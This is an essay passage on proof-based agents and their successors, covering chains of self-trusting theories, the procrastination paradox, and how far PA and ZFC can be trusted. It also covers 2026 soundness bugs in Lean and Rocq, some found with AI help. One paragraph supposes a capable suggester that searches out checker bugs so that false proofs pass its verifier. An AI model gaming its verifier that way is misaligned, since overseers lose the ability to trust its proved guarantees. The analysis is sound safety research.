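This definition is circular, because each theory refers to the next and the sequence never ends. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that such definitions still determine a unique sequence, up to equivalence. Suppose two sequences U and V both fit the definition. Assume that PA proves that they are equivalent, meaning that Uₙ and Vₙ have the same theorems for every n. All the theories contain PA, so they all prove this too. Each theory therefore proves that the axioms of Uₙ are equivalent to those of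 Vₙ, so Uₙ and Vₙ do have the same theorems. PA can carry out this argument, so PA proves that if PA proves the sequences are equivalent, then they are equivalent. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they are equivalent.

Only one sequence of theories satisfies the obvious definition, and every theory in it is inconsistent. The inconsistent sequence satisfies the definition because if Tₙ₊₁ proves every φ, the axioms of Tₙ yield every φ as well.

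Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided this collapse by attaching a condition to each axiom. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". The axioms of Tₙ are now those of PA and, for every φ,

ψ(n) → (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

For each n, ψ(n) can be checked mechanically, and PA proves it if ZFC is consistent. Tₙ therefore trusts Tₙ₊₁ on every sentence. But PA does not prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, because that is the sentence Con(ZFC), so the previous argument no longer works. This sequence, the "waterfall", closely resembles one that Albert Visser published in 1988, which Łełyk and Walsh reconstruct.

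All the theories in the waterfall are consistent if ZFC is. To show this, we first reason inside ZFC and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Then some number n codes a contradiction, so ψ(n) is false and the extra axioms of Tₙ are vacuously true, which makes Tₙ sound. The extra axioms of Tₙ₋₁ follow from the soundness of Tₙ, so Tₙ₋₁ is also sound, and so on down to T₀. ZFC therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or equivalently, that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

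Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC would verify the contradiction by calculation and so prove its own consistency, which would make ZFC inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. T₀ is therefore consistent. It proves Con(T₁), and a consistent theory containing PA proves only true universal claims, so T₁ is consistent too. The same argument shows that every later theory is consistent.

But the theories are all unsound. If we add Con(ZFC) to every Tₙ, the conditions ψ(n) are all satisfied and can be removed. The enlarged theories then fit the original definition, with PA + Con(ZFC) in place of PA, so they are all inconsistent. Each Tₙ therefore refutes Con(ZFC), that is, it proves the false existence claim that ZFC contains a contradiction.

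The waterfall is still adequate for universal goals, because they need only consistency. For other goals, it has the same faults as PA + ¬Con(PA). An agent using any of these theories would wait forever for a program to find a contradiction in ZFC.

### The procrastination paradox

A better construction cannot make the waterfall sound while keeping trust on every sentence. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with an agent that wants a certain button pressed but does not care when. Each day it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation tomorrow, with the same code. The agent reasons as follows:

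1. If it waits today, then tomorrow it will either press the button or wait again.
2. It will wait again only if it has proved that the button gets pressed later anyway.
3. It trusts its future proofs, so in that case the button does get pressed later.
4. Either way, the button gets pressed, so it is fine to wait today.

The agent waits. The next day it repeats the argument, and it never presses the button.

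A comment on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compares this reasoning to a recursion without a base case. Each agent passes responsibility to the next, and no agent has to take it. Fallenstein and Soares add that a system that replaces proofs with probabilities runs into almost the same paradox.

In 2013 Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved a theorem based on the paradox. It applies to any infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … that a program can list and that all contain PA. If each theory proves "if the next theory proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ, none of the theories is true of the ordinary natural numbers.

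To prove it, imagine a line of agents in which agent n uses Tₙ. Let Cₙ be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button". Agent n waits if Tₙ proves Cₙ, and otherwise presses. (An oracle tells the agent whether a proof exists, and the usual self-referential device makes Cₙ a sentence of arithmetic.) Tₙ can reason as follows:

1. Agent n + 1 either presses or waits.
2. If it presses, Cₙ is true.
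3. If it waits, Tₙ₊₁ proves Cₙ₊₁. Since Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, Cₙ₊₁ is true, and therefore Cₙ is too.

So Tₙ proves Cₙ, and agent n waits. This holds for every n, so no agent ever presses the button, and every Cₙ is false even though Tₙ proves it.

Agent m presses exactly when no number codes a Tₘ-proof of Cₘ, which is a universal claim. "Some successor presses" puts an existential quantifier in front of that claim, so it is Σ2, whereas with a limited proof search it would be Σ1. Because of this, the argument needs trust only on Σ2 sentences, and it proves more than the original theorem. If each theory in a computable sequence trusts the next even just on Σ2 sentences, every theory in the sequence proves a false Σ2 sentence.

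If the agents cap their proof searches, a finite calculation settles whether agent m presses, so Cₙ is a Σ1 sentence. Agents that use the waterfall still procrastinate if their caps grow slowly with n. Checking ψ(n) takes little work, so the proof of Cₙ is short, and each agent finds it and waits. Agents with Σ1-sound theories, however, cannot all wait. If agent n waits, it has proved Cₙ, so Cₙ is true and some later agent presses.

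An agent that uses ZFC throughout avoids the paradox because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from proving that its future proofs are reliable. It therefore has no justification for waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a solution to the obstacle must take care not to reintroduce the paradox. Their stack of eight theories only delays the press. The first seven agents may each wait, but the eighth has no successor it can rely on, so it presses. A stack of 10^100 levels could delay the press for 10^100 days.

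Discounting removes the paradox, just as it stops an agent from waiting for a program to halt. If pressing the button on day t is worth 0.9^t, PA proves that waiting is worth less than pressing today, so no consistent theory containing PA proves that waiting is at least as good.

### Fallenstein's chain of sound theories

Fallenstein and Paul Christiano repaired the waterfall by asking for less trust. Their theories are

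Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)),

with the same condition ψ(n) as before. PA proves each ψ(n) by calculation, so each Tₙ proves that the next theory is consistent.

These theories are all sound. The consistency proof for the waterfall works here almost unchanged. ZFC proves that if ZFC were inconsistent, some ψ(n) would be false, which would make Tₙ and every earlier theory sound. It follows, as before, that T₀ and all later theories are consistent. Unlike in the waterfall, this consistency makes the extra axioms true, because the only axiom that Tₙ adds to PA is that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if ψ(n) holds.

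Fallenstein points out that ψ(n) can refer to contradictions in T₀ itself, so the construction does not have to rely on ZFC. The theories are then consistent if PA stays consistent however many times one adds a consistency statement to it, which anyone who accepts that PA is sound already believes.

Each Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ on universal claims, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, and consistency is enough to make universal theorems true.

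This is enough for the goal "do not destroy the world", which is a universal claim G if the world is computable. A finite calculation can determine whether the successor takes action b, so b → G is also a universal claim. An agent using Tₙ can therefore prove that a successor using Tₙ₊₁ takes only actions that preserve the world. The successor can prove the same about its own successor, and so on indefinitely.

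The chain also works for a suggester-verifier with computable, discounted utilities, because "at least as good as the fallback" is then a universal claim. Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent using Tₙ can prove that if its successor proves such a comparison in Tₙ₊₁, the comparison is true.

This chain does not work for the goal "press the button eventually", which is an existence claim. The consistency of Tₙ₊₁ does not imply that the existence claims it proves are true, and Tₙ cannot prove in general that they are. If Tₙ proved that Tₙ₊₁ is Σ1-sound, it would also prove that PA is. But Tₙ amounts to PA with one true universal claim added, and no such theory proves that PA is Σ1-sound. An agent with this chain therefore can't generally justify leaving the button to its successor. It has to press the button itself, which would not be an option if the task were too long for one agent to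 finish.

Each theory in the chain is slightly weaker than the one before it. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves and also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove. T₀ is the strongest theory, but an agent that keeps it has a problem because T₀ cannot prove its own consistency.

Fallenstein conjectured that all these theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength, as PA. This is correct if we measure strength by provably total functions. Suppose PA plus a true universal claim U proves that a program halts on every input. Then PA alone proves that a modified program always halts, where the modified program runs the original while searching for a counterexample to U and stops if it finds one. Since U is true, the search never succeeds, and the modified program computes the same function as the original. Thus, for every function the first agent can compute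 with a program it can prove always halts, a distant successor also has such a program.

### How much trust an endless chain allows

Haim Gaifman had asked decades earlier whether a program could list an endless sequence of consistent theories, each proving the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently showed that it could, even when the theories are sound extensions of PA. They also showed that, if the theories are consistent, PA cannot prove the general statement that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent.

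The limit also affects Fallenstein's agents. Each agent can approve its immediate successor, but PA does not prove that all later agents can do the same. That would require PA to prove that ψ(n) holds for every n.

An endless chain can provide more trust than Fallenstein's does. Pakhomov and Walsh constructed a computable sequence of 1-consistent (Σ1-sound) theories, each of which proves the 1-consistency of the next. All of them share a false axiom, which says that a fragment of PA with induction only for Σ2 formulas has a proof p of a false existence claim. The nth theory adds that one can repeat a certain reflection principle p − n times. Because the fragment is actually Σ1-sound, p can only be a nonstandard number, so one can subtract 1 from it forever without reaching 0.

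PA refutes this false axiom, so these theories are no use to an agent that also wants PA. Łełyk and Walsh give a more general construction that works over PA. In a simplified version of it, let χ(n) be the sentence "if n codes a ZFC proof of an existence claim, that claim is true", and let

Tₙ = PA + (χ(n) → "Tₙ₊₁ is Σ1-sound").

Suppose ZFC is Σ1-sound. Then each χ(n) is true, and PA proves it, by checking a witness if necessary. Each Tₙ therefore proves that Tₙ₊₁ is Σ1-sound.

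The proof that the theories are Σ1-sound follows Fallenstein's, one level up. If ZFC were not Σ1-sound, some χ(n) would be false, and then Tₙ and all earlier theories would be sound. ZFC proves this, so it proves that if T₀ is not Σ1-sound, ZFC is. Now suppose T₀ proves a false existence claim E. ZFC + ¬E proves that T₀ proves E, so it proves that T₀ is not Σ1-sound, and hence that ZFC is. But if ZFC is Σ1-sound and E is false, ZFC does not prove E, so ZFC + ¬E is consistent. ZFC + ¬E therefore proves its own consistency and must be inconsistent. ZFC would then prove the false claim E, contrary to our assumption. So T₀ is Σ1-sound. Since T₀ proves the totality claim that T₁ is Σ1-sound, that claim is true, and likewise for every later theory. All the added axioms are therefore true, and the theories are sound.

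With this chain, an agent can leave pressing the button to its successor, as long as all the agents cap their proof searches. "The button gets pressed" is then an existence (Σ1) claim, and each theory proves that the next is sound for existence claims. Since Σ1-soundness is equivalent to Π2-soundness, each theory also proves that the next is sound for totality (Π2) claims. The agents can therefore share the goal of answering every request.

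The agents do not procrastinate forever, because some of them fail to find a short enough argument for waiting. If n codes a ZFC proof of an existence claim whose smallest witness is enormous, checking χ(n) directly takes an enormous calculation. No redesign of the chain can avoid this problem entirely. Suppose that, from some point on, each theory had a proof of the next one's Σ1-soundness of length at most k(n), for some function k that PA proves total. Then agents with slightly larger caps would all find the proof of Cₙ and wait, which is impossible when their theories are Σ1-sound. In practice the problem would arise very late, because under any ordinary coding, the number for a relevant proof has hundreds of digits or more.

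The construction fails at the next level. The corresponding condition would be "if n codes a ZFC proof of a Σ2 claim, that claim is true", but PA does not prove every true Σ2 claim. One could add the true conditions as axioms, but no program can identify them all.

Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each theory proves the 2-consistency of the next, so no other construction succeeds either. For theories containing PA, the version of the procrastination argument that uses trust only for Σ2 sentences gives the same result, because 2-consistency is equivalent to Σ2-soundness.

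The procrastination theorem is compatible with the existence of endless chains for consistency and 1-consistency. As usually stated, the theorem assumes that each theory trusts the next on every sentence, including the Σ2 sentences that the proof needs. A chain for 1-consistency does not provide this trust. If its agents have unlimited searches, a parent that knows its successor has proved "some later agent presses" still cannot conclude that some later agent does.

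| What each theory proves about the next | Is there an endless computable chain of theories that have the property? | A goal that needs this much trust |
|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | Yes, and they can be sound | The system never enters the bad state |
| It is 1-consistent | Yes, and they can be sound | Every request eventually gets an answer |
| It is 2-consistent | No | From some time on, the system stays stable |
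| All its theorems are true (as a schema) | No, though they can all be consistent | Any goal expressible in arithmetic |

For the last two rows, a designer can still use the finite stack. Łełyk and Walsh show that endless chains for 2-consistency exist if no program has to list them, although the details depend on how a formula describes the sequence. An agent could not use such a chain to build one successor after another, because it would need a program that produces the next theory.

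Pakhomov and Walsh's own proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem instead of an imaginary button. Let D be the statement that some program lists a chain for 2-consistency whose first theory, T₀, is 2-consistent. They add D to elementary arithmetic and reason in the resulting theory. By definition, T₀ is consistent with every true Π2 claim. One of these is the claim that the rest of the list continues the chain, which is Π2 because it has the form "for every n there is a proof of a certain kind". T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent, so T₀ and this claim together imply D, with T₁ as the first theory. Since T₀ is consistent with the claim, elementary arithmetic plus D is consistent. That theory has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, and D is false.

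The same argument gives a stronger result for goals that concern all sets or all infinite sequences, such as "whatever infinite sequence of numbers the users enter, the program eventually stops". Such a goal is Π11, meaning it has the form "for every set X, …", where the rest quantifies only over numbers. A Π11-sound theory is consistent with every true claim that some set has a given arithmetical property. "Some set codes an endless chain" is a claim of this kind, so the chain no longer has to be one that a program can list. Pakhomov and Walsh conclude that there is no endless sequence, computable or not, of Π11-sound extensions of ACA0 in which each theory proves the Π11-soundness of the next.

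Every Π11-sound extension of ACA0 can be given an ordinal rank, which falls each time an agent hands over to a successor whose Π11-soundness it has proved. Walsh (2020), in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*, observes that the same pattern holds for theories that arise in practice even when each proves only the next one's consistency. All known endless chains of such consistency proofs use self-reference or similar tricks. A designer who wants an unending line of successors therefore has to construct their theories specially, and for Π11 goals no construction will work.

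## Estimating how likely a theory is to be unsound

Every guarantee for a proof-based agent and its successors assumes that some theory is consistent, Σ1-sound or sound. By Gödel's second theorem, a theory strong enough to be useful cannot prove this about itself, so the designer has to estimate how likely the assumption is to be false. The evidence for consistency differs from the evidence for Σ1-soundness.

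### What a clean record shows

Mathematicians have used PA and ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction. If either theory had a short proof of one, somebody would probably have found it by now, so the record supports consistency. It doesn't distinguish Σ1-sound theories from merely consistent ones, because neither kind can prove a contradiction.

For illustration, suppose a designer initially gives a theory a 90% chance of being Σ1-sound, a 2% chance of being consistent but not Σ1-sound, and an 8% chance of being inconsistent. Suppose also that an inconsistent theory would have had a 25% chance of lasting this long without anyone finding a contradiction. By Bayes' rule, the fact that no one has found one cuts the chance of inconsistency from 8% to about 2.1%. The chance that the theory is consistent but not Σ1-sound rises slightly, from 2% to about 2.1%.

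A search through a theory's proofs can reveal one symptom of the second fault. If T proves ¬Con(T), then T is either inconsistent or not Σ1-sound. PA + ¬Con(PA) fails this test immediately, but other theories that are not Σ1-sound pass it. If ZFC is consistent, PA + ¬Con(ZFC) proves a false existence claim but does not prove its own inconsistency. If it did, PA would prove that Con(PA) implies Con(ZFC). Since ZFC proves Con(PA), ZFC would then prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent.

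The designer therefore needs other grounds for believing that the theory is Σ1-sound, such as an intended model, a Gentzen-style proof, or a derivation from another theory they already trust.

### The case for Peano arithmetic

In 2010 the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky gave a lecture on what would happen if the foundations of mathematics were inconsistent. He suspected that someone might one day find a contradiction in PA. About a year later the Princeton mathematician Edward Nelson announced a proof that even a small fragment of PRA is inconsistent. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error, and Nelson withdrew the claim but still called the consistency of PA an open problem. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (Chow, 2019) describes both episodes and gives three arguments that PA is consistent.

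The simplest argument that PA is sound appeals to its intended model, the ordinary natural numbers. PA's axioms are true of these numbers and its rules of inference preserve truth, so all its theorems are true, which is full soundness. Theories much weaker than ZFC can formalise this argument. It assumes that every property definable in the language of arithmetic either holds of a number or does not, however many times "some" and "every" alternate in the definition. Voevodsky worried that, because no program can decide all such properties, we might have no way to check which of P and ¬P is true of the numbers if we had proofs of both.

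Gentzen's proof avoids this assumption. Chow explains it as a game played with a finite list of sentences, which you win by getting a true numerical statement such as 2 + 2 = 4 onto the list. If you pick a sentence that begins with "some", you add an instance of your choice. If you pick one that begins with "every", an opponent replaces it with an instance. Having a winning strategy takes the place of being true. Gentzen showed how to convert any PA proof into a winning strategy for its conclusion. Since 0 = 1 has no winning strategy, PA does not prove it. PRA can prove every step except that play always ends, which needs the principle that no program produces an infinite descent through the ordinals below ε0.

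If the principle about descents is true, the same game shows that PA is Σ1-sound, meaning that every existence claim PA proves is true. Any existence claim can be rewritten as saying that a certain equation has a solution in the natural numbers. In the game for such a statement, the opponent never gets a move. You try numbers until one solves the equation, and that solution gives a witness for the original claim.

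Voevodsky objected that Gentzen had merely declared the principle self-evident, and that by Gödel's theorem the usual forms of induction cannot prove it. Chow replies that Gentzen did argue for it, using induction that is unremarkable by normal mathematical standards. Chow can make sense of the objection only as a demand for a proof in a strictly weaker system. That demand would rule out all consistency proofs, not just those for PA. Objecting that no program can compute where a descent stops would count against a sizeable part of mathematics.

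Harvey Friedman addressed people who trust ordinary analysis but find general induction principles artificial. He showed that a contradiction in PA would produce one in a weak base theory plus the statement that every bounded sequence of rationals has a subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together. With RCA0 as the base theory, the combination proves all of PA's axioms, so it would also prove any false existence claim that PA proves. Relative consistency proofs do not always preserve soundness for existence claims. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, but only PA is Σ1-sound.

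Chow also imagines a strict formalist, for whom mathematical symbols have no meaning and no argument can settle whether PA is consistent. This person can check proofs line by line but has no conclusive reason to believe that a program searching for positive whole numbers with a² = 2b² will never succeed. Someone who held this view consistently would have no use for a proof-based agent, because the agent relies on theorems to predict what programs do.

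None of these doubts comes with evidence of a contradiction, and rejecting all three arguments means rejecting much of ordinary mathematics. A designer who uses calculus to model the agent's environment has little reason to think PA is the least reliable assumption.

### ZFC and large cardinals

ZFC also has an intended model, in which sets appear in stages and each stage contains every subset of the previous one. This picture is less clear than the picture of the natural numbers, because it depends on what "every subset" of an infinite set means.

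Large cardinal axioms further support both the consistency and the soundness of ZFC, but only for someone who already accepts them. If an inaccessible cardinal exists, there is a universe of sets of that size, which is a model of ZFC whose natural numbers are the ordinary ones. Every arithmetical theorem of ZFC is then true. Some proposed large cardinal axioms have failed, however. William Reinhardt proposed a very strong one in the late 1960s, and Kenneth Kunen proved in 1971 that it contradicts ZFC.

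Natural theories seem to be linearly ordered by strength, and many set theorists see this pattern as support for large cardinals. Here S counts as at most as strong as T if a fixed base theory proves that Con(T) implies Con(S). The pattern extends to theories from unrelated parts of mathematics, and Harvey Friedman called it "one of the great mysteries" of the foundations of mathematics. Meadows (2025) argues in *The Consistency Hierarchy Thesis* that the pattern is evidence for the importance of large cardinal axioms, because most natural theories examined so far have turned out to be exactly as strong as ZFC with one of these axioms. Meadows describes the support for the pattern as essentially empirical.

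Hamkins (2025), in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, gives three reasons to think it may be an illusion:

- Set theorists designed many large cardinal axioms as strengthened versions of earlier ones, so naturally they line up. Hamkins quotes Mirna Džamonja, who sees the pattern as "just a consequence of definitions mostly being variants of each other".
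- Important cases are still open. Nobody knows how one supercompact cardinal compares in strength with two strongly compact ones, although strongly compact cardinals are among the oldest large cardinal notions.
- The standard methods could not reveal an exception. Forcing and inner models turn one model of set theory into another without changing which arithmetical sentences are true. To show that neither of two theories is at least as strong as the other, one needs models that disagree about arithmetic.

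The last point, which Hamkins calls the confirmation-bias argument, weakens the pattern as evidence, but the same methods can also carry soundness over from one theory to another. If they turn every model of T into a model of S with the same natural numbers, then T proves every arithmetical theorem of S, as ZF does for ZFC. So if T is Σ1-sound, S is too. Many comparisons of strength in set theory therefore give an agent relative Σ1-soundness as well as relative consistency.

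Ordering theories by consistency strength constrains the probabilities a designer can assign. If S is at most as strong as T, the chance that S is inconsistent cannot exceed the chance that T is. But even a perfect linear ordering would not show much about whether the theories in it are consistent. An inconsistent theory goes to the top, because the base theory proves that it is inconsistent, and so the assumption that it is consistent implies everything.

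### The cautious enumeration of ZFC

Hamkins looks for exceptions to the pattern that are more natural than the familiar self-referential ones. One family of axioms has the form "there are at least as many inaccessible cardinals as the number of steps this program takes". For suitable programs, no two of these axioms are comparable in strength, even though none of the programs actually halts, so every axiom requires infinitely many inaccessible cardinals.

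Another exception is the cautious enumeration of ZFC. A program lists the axioms of ZFC one by one, but stops if it finds a proof from the axioms listed so far that ZFC is inconsistent. Hamkins considers this natural because anyone who came across such a proof would stop and think. If ZFC does not prove ¬Con(ZFC), the program never stops and lists exactly the axioms of ZFC. Even so, the statement that the listed theory is consistent is strictly weaker than Con(ZFC):

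1. ZFC + Con(ZFC) is consistent, by the assumption that ZFC does not prove ¬Con(ZFC). By Gödel's second theorem, it has a model M in which ZFC + Con(ZFC) is inconsistent.
2. In M, ZFC is therefore consistent but proves ¬Con(ZFC). The program finds this proof at some nonstandard stage and stops, so in M the list is finite.
3. ZFC proves that each finite part of itself is consistent. In M, it therefore proves that the list is consistent.
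4. Also in M, ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is consistent and so has a model. In that model the list is consistent, but ZFC is not.

A doubly cautious program also stops if ZFC proves that ZFC proves its own inconsistency. Its consistency statement is weaker still, and further programs can continue this weakening forever. Hamkins also varies the warning sign to produce infinitely many programs that all list ZFC but have mutually independent consistency statements.

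Meadows disputes the proposed counterexamples, but mainly argues that without a definition of "natural" it is hard to see what would confirm or refute the thesis. Hamkins also thinks set theorists should replace the word with something more precise.

The dispute matters less for an agent because the cautious programs all list the same axioms, so the agent acts on the same theorems and runs the same risk with any of them. Their lists differ only in nonstandard models. Hamkins's examples weaken an argument for large cardinals but give no reason to think ZFC is unsound.

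### Turing machines that halt only if ZFC is inconsistent

A Turing machine is a minimal computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a table with a fixed number of states. Such a machine can search for a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF and halt if it finds one. The axiom of choice adds no arithmetical theorems to ZF, so the machine also halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent.

BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* tracks the smallest known machines whose behaviour ZF cannot settle. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson presented the first in 2016, with 7,910 states, though it tests a different statement, due to Harvey Friedman. Stefan O'Rear reached 748 states the same month, and Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025. The record fell four times in eleven days in October 2026, to 335, 254, 230 and 215 states. ChatGPT helped find the machines with 254 and 230 states, and Claude helped formalise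 the last three. Vladimir Reshetnikov's 215-state machine, from 21 October, was the smallest at the end of that month.

A Turing machine with 215 states and two symbols, whose table has only 430 instructions, halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. Believing that ZFC is consistent means predicting that this machine never halts. If that prediction is wrong, the machine will eventually halt, though perhaps after too many steps for anyone to observe. An agent that uses ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) predicts that the machine will halt, and if the machine in fact runs forever, no finite run can reveal the mistake.

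The busy beaver number BB(215) is the largest number of steps that any 215-state machine takes before halting, so a 215-state machine still running after that many steps never halts. Knowing this number would settle the matter in principle, but ZFC cannot prove its value if ZFC is sound for arithmetic. The number is also far too large to be of practical use, since even BB(5) is 47,176,870.

The size of these machines doesn't indicate how likely a theory is to be unsound. The smallest machine built specifically for PA has 372 states, and one for ZFC with arbitrarily large subtle cardinals, a much stronger theory, has 493. PA's machine is larger than ZF's because people have put more effort into compressing ZF's.

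### What proof checkers assume

In practice, an agent would act on proofs that a program had accepted. The choice of program brings its own axioms:

| Checker | Logic | Strength | Common additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle/HOL | Classical higher-order logic, with an infinite type and choice | Weaker than ZFC | Axioms that users declare |
| Lean | Type theory with an endless series of levels | ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, if one includes the standard axioms | Three standard axioms, including choice; trust in compiled code |
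| Rocq (formerly Coq) | A similar type theory, without the law of excluded middle | Stronger than ZF, according to BusyBeaverWiki | Excluded middle, choice and others |

*Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents a Lean checker written in Lean, cites Mario Carneiro's 2019 proof that Lean's theory is consistent. The proof interprets types as sets and Lean's natural numbers as the ordinary ones, so it also shows that Lean proves only true existence claims, provided that ZFC with finitely many inaccessible cardinals also proves only true ones.

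A designer can easily adopt these stronger axioms by accident. If the agent is supposed to use PA but accepts any arithmetical theorem proved in Lean, its real base theory is Lean's. To keep to PA, the agent has to represent PA proofs as objects and use Lean only to check that each one follows PA's rules.

### Bugs found in 2026

Checkers like Lean and Rocq rely on a kernel, a relatively small program that must approve every proof. A bug in the kernel can let through a proof of False, Lean's name for a contradiction, from which every other theorem follows. *Lean4Lean* reports that nobody found such a bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. Lean 4 did much worse in the summer of 2026, when people began using AI to look for bugs.

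Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. A more serious bug followed within days. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple number sequence, produced with AI assistance. The disproof exploited a gap in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. According to the project's account, quoted in skybrian's post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

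This bug also affected comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources. According to the notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), nanoda, an independent checker, did not have the bug, but Kumar had shown how a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Lean 4.33.0 (2026) fixed several more soundness bugs in August. In September, Lean 4.34.0 (2026) closed three more ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models. One of the bogus proofs also passed nanoda. Another required a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, because it worked by making a 32-bit counter overflow.

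Errors outside the kernel can also make a theory unsound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as approved because the compiled version of a function that extracts part of a string did not match the function's logical definition. Lean users can let a proof rely on the output of compiled code, which adds an axiom that the code computes what its definition says. A mismatch like this one makes that axiom false.

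Rocq had similar trouble. It sorts types into levels so that no type can contain itself, and users can switch off the check that enforces this. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) describes a bug that left the check off after the user's request to disable it had expired, while Rocq reported that it was on again. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* explains how the command that lists a proof's assumptions can fail to list the unsafe setting, though a separate checker, coqchk, rejects the file. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-72704* describes a third bug, which let Rocq accept a recursion that never ends and led to a proof that a number equals its own successor. That proof depended on two extra axioms as well as the bug. The project keeps a list of critical bugs since version 8.0, some of them still unfixed.

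Judging by past failures, bugs in proof-checking software are a larger risk than unsound axioms. Nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC in a century, while people found several proofs of False in Lean in one summer. A checker bug is also worse, because even an agent with universal goals is unsafe if its checker accepts a contradiction.

According to Lean's notes, the three September bugs require deliberately constructed input, so someone checking their own honest proofs is unlikely to trigger them. A suggester-verifier is more exposed because its suggester can be any program, and a capable one searching for anything the verifier will accept may find a bug before it finds a real proof. Rute (2025) wrote on Lean's discussion forum in December that such exploits by AI had been rare so far, but also warned that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust".

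Using two independent checkers helps, but less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular bad proof, there would be a 1 in a million chance of both accepting it only if their failures were unrelated. Shared design mistakes and proofs built to fool both checkers make it more likely that both fail.

### A numerical choice

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a year about the pumps in a water network. With PA, it finds a proof for a better action in 900 cases and takes its fallback in the other 100. With a stronger theory, such as ZFC plus an inaccessible cardinal, it finds a proof in 60 of those 100. Each of these 60 actions is 2 units better than the fallback, a gain of 120 units a year. If one of the 60 theorems is false, acting on it is 50,000 units worse than the fallback.

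Let q be the probability that the agent acts on one false theorem during the year because it uses the stronger theory. Switching from PA to the stronger theory then changes the expected result by

120 − 50,002 × q,

since a false theorem costs 50,000 and also forfeits the 2 units that a true one would have brought. The choice flips at q = 0.24%.

Suppose the designer takes PA to be sound and gives the stronger theory a 0.1% chance of being inconsistent and a 0.3% chance of being consistent but not Σ1-sound. For simplicity, assume that either fault would make exactly one of the 60 theorems false if it can affect the kind of theorem the agent uses.

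| Theorems the agent acts on | Faults that matter | q | Expected change per year | Better theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal claims | Inconsistency | 0.1% | +70 | The stronger one |
| Existence or totality claims | Both | 0.4% | −80 | PA |

So the same beliefs about the axioms lead to different choices for different goals. Bugs in the checker may well be the largest part of the agent's total risk, but they barely affect the comparison because the agent would use the same checker with either theory.

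The designer can measure how many extra proofs the stronger theory finds by running both theories on past decisions, and engineers can estimate the value of better pumping and the cost of a failure. The 0.1% and 0.3% are guesses, and no experiment can replace them with measured frequencies.

The assumption that a faulty theory would lead the agent to prove a false theorem is also a guess, and it matters just as much. If a faulty theory had only a 1 in 100 chance of producing a false theorem among the 60, the choice would change when the chance of a fault reached 24% instead of 0.24%. But if the theory is inconsistent and the agent's search finds the contradiction, the agent can prove that any action is good, and all 1,000 decisions are at risk.

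The threshold also depends on how long the agent is in service. A theory is either sound or not, so ten years of use are not ten independent chances of a fault. Over ten years, the gain grows to 1,200. If a fault would cause a single disaster in that time, the threshold rises to 2.4%. If it would cause one every year, the threshold stays at 0.24%.

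## Acting when the soundness of the theory is uncertain

The water-network calculation compared two theories but kept the agent's rule of action fixed. A designer who cannot rule out a false axiom can also change the rule so that a false theorem does less damage. The usual test case will be T, the theory PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent but proves that a search for a contradiction in PA succeeds.

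### Asking for a witness or a deadline

The agent that waits forever for its payoff acts on the bare theorem that a program halts. Suppose it may act on an existence claim only if the theorem also states a bound, as in "the program halts within 1,000 days". A consistent theory containing PA never proves a false claim of this kind. The program never halts, so T proves no bound for it, and the agent takes the 5. The designer then has to believe only that the theory is consistent, not that it is Σ1-sound.

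The agent needs only a bound, not the witness. Suppose a program turns files into 256-bit fingerprints. There are 2^256 possible fingerprints, so among any 2^256 + 1 files, at least two share a fingerprint. An agent can safely rely on this theorem and refuse to treat fingerprints as unique, even if nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint.

The bound must be a number, or an expression such as 2^1000 that one could in principle work out. If the agent accepts any description of a number, the rule has no effect, because T proves that the program halts by "the first day on which the search finds a contradiction".

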